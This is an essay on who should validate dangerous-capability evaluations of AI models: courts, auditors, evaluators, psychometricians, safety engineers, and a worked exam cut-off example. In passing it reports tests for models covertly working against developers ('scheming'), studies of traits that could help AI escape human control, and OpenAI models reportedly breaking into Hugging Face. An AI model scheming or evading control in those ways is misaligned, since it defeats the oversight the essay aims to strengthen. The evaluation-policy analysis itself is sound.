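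Some people want the law to play a larger part in deciding whether an evaluation is good enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that legislators should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The non-profit Fathom has promoted legislation for "independent verification organizations" that would check companies' work. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

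A duty to hire an auditor would help with access and perhaps with time, but it wouldn't by itself determine who is qualified. Legislators could license organisations for general competence in AI, but it might turn out that none of them employs a virologist. They could instead license separate specialists for biology, security and statistics, but someone would then need to combine the specialists' opinions.

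### How the question could reach a court

California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state may not need a dangerous-capability evaluation to prove these incidents happened, and the case could settle before anyone argues about such an evaluation.

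If evaluations do come up, their validity will matter more for some purposes than for others. The state might use a high score on a hacking test to show that OpenAI had a warning. It would mainly have to prove that OpenAI knew the score and took it seriously, since even a flawed test can give a warning. OpenAI might instead use its evaluations to show that it had good reason to expect its safeguards to hold. The state would then want to know whether the tests could support that belief, and both sides would look for experts.

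The choice of experts the judge heard would depend partly on the court. In a California state court, a party relying on a new scientific technique might have to satisfy the general acceptance rule, so the judge might have to decide whether the relevant community was AI evaluators, security testers or measurement specialists. In federal court, Rule 702 would let the judge look at testing and error rates instead. But an error rate would be hard to establish for a test meant to show that a model can't do something, because better elicitation might have changed the result.

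## Should the field a method comes from or the field that uses it set the standard?

AI evaluators, security testers and measurement specialists each have a reasonable claim to set the standard, but it may be unclear why the choice between them matters. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a method's credibility should depend on evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limitations. Its origin, popularity and acceptance by professionals are not enough. That seems right, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

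The main candidates to validate a borrowed evaluation are experts from the method's source field, the AI evaluators who adapted it, measurement specialists, and experts in the relevant harm or in safety engineering. Another option is to give each group the questions it knows best. Under any of these arrangements, the validators may gain from a particular answer or know too little about AI models, and some questions belong to no existing field.

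### The source field

People who have used a method for decades know how it tends to fail. Medical researchers learned to distrust substitute measures after heart drugs that improved those measures turned out to increase deaths. AI evaluators who borrow a method without learning its history may repeat such mistakes, for instance by relying too much on a language model's score on a virology exam.

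Part of this argument has already been made about AI red teaming. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found it unclear how AI red teaming relates to the original practice in cybersecurity, and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes AI red teams for looking narrowly for technical flaws in models and neglecting decades of good practice in security. But AI evaluators could learn from security testers without giving them the final say. The full argument, that the source field should set the standard, is an inference from cases in other fields, such as the Illinois ruling in which the court looked to doctors and optometrists to judge the police eye test.

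A field's experience with a method may not apply when the method is used on a new subject. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a human test to an AI model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. A reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Psychologists choose and score their questions using answers from a defined group of people, and the same score may mean something else outside that group.

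Suppose a model answers 5, on a scale from 1 to 5, to every question on a personality test. Test designers reverse the scoring of some questions, so that agreeing with "I am shy" lowers the score for being outgoing. If they reverse half the questions, the model's average score is 3, which is close to a typical person's even though the model gave every question the same answer.

Psychometricians call the condition that a test must meet here *measurement invariance*:

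P(answers | ability, group) = P(answers | ability)

Once you know how able a test-taker is, learning whether it is a person or a model should not change which answers you expect. A virology exam would fail this condition if models did better on memorised facts, and worse on practical troubleshooting, than virologists of the same overall ability. A model and a virologist who both scored 60% would then have different strengths.

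Defenders of the source field can reply that psychometricians invented this check, so they are well placed to find out whether a human test works on a model. That is a good reason to let them raise objections that evaluators have to answer, but not to let them approve a test for AI because of its record with people. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI evaluators can also run checks that psychologists can't. They can reorder the answer options and give the same model the same exam again, or train several models on the same material before comparing them.

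Source fields also have interests of their own, as the optometrists' association that endorsed the police eye test did.

### The AI evaluators

AI evaluators can argue that their subject is unlike anything the older fields test. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, list several differences. Developers build these systems for open-ended use, which makes it hard to say exactly what a test should measure. The same input can produce different outputs, and long conversations can create risks that a single question would not reveal.

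Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluation to become a science in its own right, with testable theories and instruments that improve over time. Early thermometers gave conflicting readings, and attempts to reconcile them led to better instruments and a better understanding of temperature. AI evaluators could similarly compare their results before release with what happens afterwards. For example, if a model's code passed every test but users often misunderstood it, evaluators could add a readability test. They would get much less of this feedback when evaluating biological weapons capabilities.

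Weidinger and colleagues don't go as far as giving evaluators the final say, since they take many of their lessons from aviation, medicine and car safety. Several of these researchers work for AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic.

The usual worry is that evaluators will go easy on companies, but they can also gain from alarming results. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that outside evaluators who depend on AI companies for continued work have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, harrymayne1 describes an argument that "scary demos" are useful even if they exaggerate a risk, because they attract talent and funding. harrymayne1 accepts that they probably bring in more resources than they misdirect, but objects that exaggeration damages the field's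 credibility and makes progress harder to measure. The two incentives may not cancel out, because a company's contractor mainly has the first and a grant-funded charity mainly has the second.

Evaluators can answer that they criticise one another. The same post discusses the UK AI Security Institute's critique of tests for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers. The institute wanted less reliance on anecdotes, proper control conditions and no exaggerated findings. This is an example of self-correction, but the institute drew its lessons from older research in another field, on whether apes can learn language.

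Kalkar et al. also worry about the overlap between evaluators and AI companies' staff. People who share colleagues and assumptions may miss the same faults even without a financial incentive.

### Specialists in measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, make the fullest case for learning from measurement specialists. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things such as ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and which people define differently. Wallach and colleagues separate four levels:

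1. The broad idea, with all its possible meanings.
2. An explicit definition that connects the idea to things people can observe.
3. The instrument, including its questions, instructions and scoring rules.
4. The measurements it produces.

For a biological threat, the broad idea might be that a model "helps people make weapons". The definition might be that the model raises the share of novices who complete certain laboratory tasks in eight weeks. The instrument would be an uplift trial's protocol, and the measurements would be the success rates.

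Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a measurement instrument without stating a definition. As a result, people who would have objected to the definition never see it. For example, two mathematics benchmarks are both presented as measures of mathematical reasoning, but the creators of one had problem-solving in mind and the creators of the other had contributions to research.

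Some AI researchers reply that evaluating AI isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues answer that many of the concepts involved are social, because AI systems do human tasks and affect people. This argument is convincing for uplift trials, where a person uses the model, but less so for hacking, because anyone can check whether a model took control of a computer.

A more serious problem is that a measurement specialist may not know what an attacker needs, and could produce a precise test of the wrong thing. Wallach and colleagues largely accept this. They want policymakers, users and subject experts to debate the definition of what is being measured. They also say that evaluators can use the framework without consulting social scientists, though they recommend consulting them when much depends on the result. Their argument therefore supports using measurement methods more than it supports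 deferring to measurement specialists.

Specialists who use the same framework can also disagree. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied the validity framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to 19 studies of traits that might help AI systems escape human control. Three co-authors rated each study separately using a fixed list of questions, and the majority decided the final rating.

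One of these traits was *situational awareness*, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Strict scoring of the evidence made it "highly implausible" that the models had this trait, but generous scoring could change the verdict to "weakly plausible". For the verdict to change, raters using the same studies and questions only had to move the line between weak and insufficient evidence. Experts can use a shared framework to find where they disagree, but not to determine who is right.

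Measurement specialists also face questions that no field has answered. Sühr and colleagues ask whether a model should count as one test-taker or, because instructions can change its behaviour so much, as a whole population. They also ask what a representative sample of models would be. One online leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were derived from a few originals. Psychometricians can explain why a test needs a well-defined population, but they can't define one for AI.

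Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies had high external validity. They suspect that nobody could responsibly run a study with high external validity for the most dangerous traits.

### Experts in the harm and in safety engineering

A virology exam is worth giving to a model only because someone might use a virus to hurt people, so the experts who study such attacks have an obvious claim to judge it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues more generally for independent subject experts, because companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, and regulators can demand evaluations but rarely know enough to design the criteria. To fill this gap, it proposes a method that combines experts' judgement with automated scoring.

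Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* makes a similar argument about political topics and breaking news. Forum AI supplies panels of experts, so it would benefit if AI companies agreed. This shows that people who build or test models aren't the only ones with a stake in the answer, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Experts on a harm may also disagree about it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, in which biosecurity experts disagreed significantly about how much risk AI adds. A company that selects its own experts can therefore influence the result. This would be easier to notice if the company followed the testing Standards' disclosure rules for expert judges.

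Safety engineers make a different claim, that AI companies have taken established terms from their field and changed the meaning (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). For example, a *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers therefore need to know what level of risk is acceptable before they write one. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead used the safety case to set that level.

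Safety engineers often state such targets as numbers. There are four standard levels, ranging from the lowest, at which a safety system may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, to the highest, at which it may fail 0.001% to 0.01% of those times. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than 10% of the time, testers need 29 independent trials without a failure. Showing that it fails less than 0.01% of the time takes about 30,000. An AI company that borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without doing this kind of work would give a misleading impression of rigour.

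But these calculations work better for equipment that fails at random than for a model that people attack on purpose. If one request in a million gets past a safeguard, an attacker may search for that request and then share it. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that misuse is an old problem, seen in nuclear technology and computer crime. They add that aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general, and they want AI evaluations to be equally specific.

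That is a reasonable demand for a military system, their main subject, but it is harder to meet for a chatbot that anyone can use for almost anything. They also called some claims about models' dangerous abilities speculative. That view became much harder to defend for hacking after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Khlaaf and Myers West are most helpful on who should decide how much risk to accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to tolerate it. He still recommended a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Experts can usefully propose a limit, provided someone accountable to the public can reject it.

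### Dividing the questions between fields

If each group judges only what it knows, virologists don't have to assess a model's software, and AI engineers don't have to answer questions about viruses. Wallach and colleagues support this kind of division, with people who understand a concept challenging its definition and people who understand an instrument looking for faults in how it works.

Their main example is a test that counts text demeaning to certain social groups. Disabled people might notice that the definition leaves out the habit of calling them "inspirational". Technical auditors might find that a bug has left one type of demeaning text out of the total. Neither group would be likely to find the other's problem.

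Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work among institutions. Research bodies would run validation studies, evaluators would justify the method they chose, and a separate oversight body would decide whether the justification was sufficient. The oversight body would approve evaluators only for particular kinds of work, so an organisation qualified to assess an AI tutor wouldn't automatically be allowed to test a model's hacking skills. Most of these institutions don't exist yet. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and they propose compulsory fees that would benefit evaluators.

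Companies still fall short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for how it used outsiders to vet its test protocols. The developer sought outside input when it saw fit, without naming organisations or setting adequate criteria for their expertise. The review called for outsiders to check whether the protocols were sound, not just provide information.

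When the work is divided, experts may each check their own part without anyone checking that the parts fit together. A biologist could approve an exam's questions, a statistician its length and an engineer its software, while nobody checked whether the automatic scoring rule still matched what the biologist considers a correct answer. Thurnherr and colleagues make the related point that people may need to know a great deal about how a test was developed before they can interpret its results.

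One remedy is a consortium of specialists with a single lead organisation accountable for the work, an arrangement Kalkar and colleagues would allow. The lead could keep a list of assumptions like Barnett and Thiergart's, which would at least show which ones no expert will vouch for.

Thurnherr and colleagues offer nine criteria for deciding who should *develop* a test, and only some of them also help decide who should validate it. They would give publicly accountable bodies a larger role when both companies and outside evaluators have conflicting incentives, which makes sense for validation too. They would also let the quickest group develop an urgently needed test, but letting the quickest group approve it would be a bad idea.

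### A written exam with a cut-off score

An invented example shows how authority could be divided. Suppose regulators give every new model a written biology exam and flag those that score above a cut-off. Suppose also that 5% of models are dangerous, and that the exam flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. The exam flags 45 of these and 190 of the 950 safe models, so about 19% of the 235 flagged models are dangerous. Of the 765 models it clears, 5, or about 0.7%, are dangerous.

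The exam catches 90% of dangerous models, but only 19% of the models it flags are dangerous, because safe models are so much more common. If 20% of models were dangerous and nothing else changed, about 53% of flagged models and 3% of cleared ones would be dangerous. The exam's results could therefore become less reassuring from one year to the next even if the exam stayed the same.

| Input or decision | Who can judge it | Main difficulty |
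|---|---|---|
| What counts as "dangerous" | Biosecurity specialists propose a definition, and public officials adopt one | Specialists disagree about how much help is too much |
| 5% of models are dangerous | Biosecurity specialists and AI evaluators together | Nobody has counted, and the share changes as models improve |
| The exam flags 90% of dangerous models | Laboratory biologists and trial statisticians, with AI engineers to check that models are doing their best | Researchers need models that they know to be dangerous for reasons other than the exam |
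| The exam flags 20% of safe models | The same group, with AI engineers to check whether models have memorised the questions | Showing that a model is safe is harder than showing that it is dangerous |
| The arithmetic and its margins of error | Statisticians | They have to rely on everyone else's figures |
| The cut-off score | Public officials, after hearing from all the experts | Companies and the public bear different costs |

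The 90% would be especially hard to establish. If the exam flagged nine of ten models known to be dangerous, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. At the low end, almost 3% of cleared models would be dangerous instead of 0.7%. The interval also assumes that the ten models are independent. If they were all versions of one original, the evidence would be much weaker, and a biologist might not think to check whether they were. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices would be a good way to identify dangerous models, but it would be far too slow and expensive to repeat for each one.

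Choosing the cut-off, by contrast, means weighing false alarms against missed dangerous models. If a higher cut-off flagged 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, regulators would flag 35 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about 27% of flagged models would be dangerous. But they would clear 15 dangerous models instead of 5, or about 1.7% of all cleared models.

Compared with the higher cut-off, the lower one catches 10 more dangerous models and wrongly flags 95 more safe ones. It is the better choice if missing a dangerous model is more than 9.5 times as bad as flagging a safe one. A statistician can calculate that ratio, and a biosecurity specialist and an economist can describe the possible consequences of each mistake. None of them has special authority to say how the public should weigh a delayed product against a possible epidemic.

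The answer also depends on what happens to a flagged model. A low cut-off makes sense if the model only has to go through a more thorough test, because a false alarm then does relatively little harm. A false alarm does much more harm if regulators ban the model. Experts who set a cut-off without knowing what it will trigger would be guessing at its purpose, which is why the FDA asks for a context of use first.

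### Who decides when the experts disagree?

Dividing the questions between fields doesn't help when two fields claim the same question. Suppose a virologist thinks that passing the exam shows practical knowledge, while a psychometrician thinks that a model's score can't be interpreted because the designers calibrated the exam on people. Both have relevant expertise, and neither can overrule the other. At the moment, the AI company usually decides which to believe.

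New state laws could change this a little. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law, passed in September 2026, that lets a state agency recognise evaluators who show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". The agency will have to judge which methods are good, though the law doesn't require AI companies to use these evaluators. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits of catastrophic risk. The auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law doesn't specify who judges their competence.

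Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitration authority make binding decisions about access to information, and that a panel of approved evaluators who weren't involved in the original work review disputed findings. Anything left unresolved would stay visible in the record. These procedures are for disputes between a company and its evaluator. They wouldn't necessarily settle a dispute between a virologist and a psychometrician, and a panel of virologists might well side with the virologist.

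How courts and regulators treat other tests suggests ways to handle such a dispute, though applying them to AI is an inference. An arbiter could ask both experts to agree beforehand on an experiment that would change their minds. An obvious choice would be to compare scores on written tests with results from harmless laboratory work.

The arbiter could also ask whether a narrower claim would satisfy both sides. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test too weak for a broad claim can still support a more limited one. The virologist and the psychometrician might agree that a high score justifies a closer look, even if they can't agree that it shows a virologist's skill. The Illinois court treated the eye test similarly.

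Experts won't resolve some disagreements in the time available, so the arbiter also needs a default. If a company may release a model whenever experts disagree, it has a reason to look for an expert who will dissent. If any disagreement prevents release, a competitor or a determined critic could keep a safe model off the market by creating one.

Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that companies can't pass by withholding information. They leave it to regulators, courts and others to decide what should follow from a finding. One sensible rule would require more agreement before release when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse. Legislators should set that rule, preferably before a particular company is waiting for a decision, because it again involves deciding how much risk to accept.
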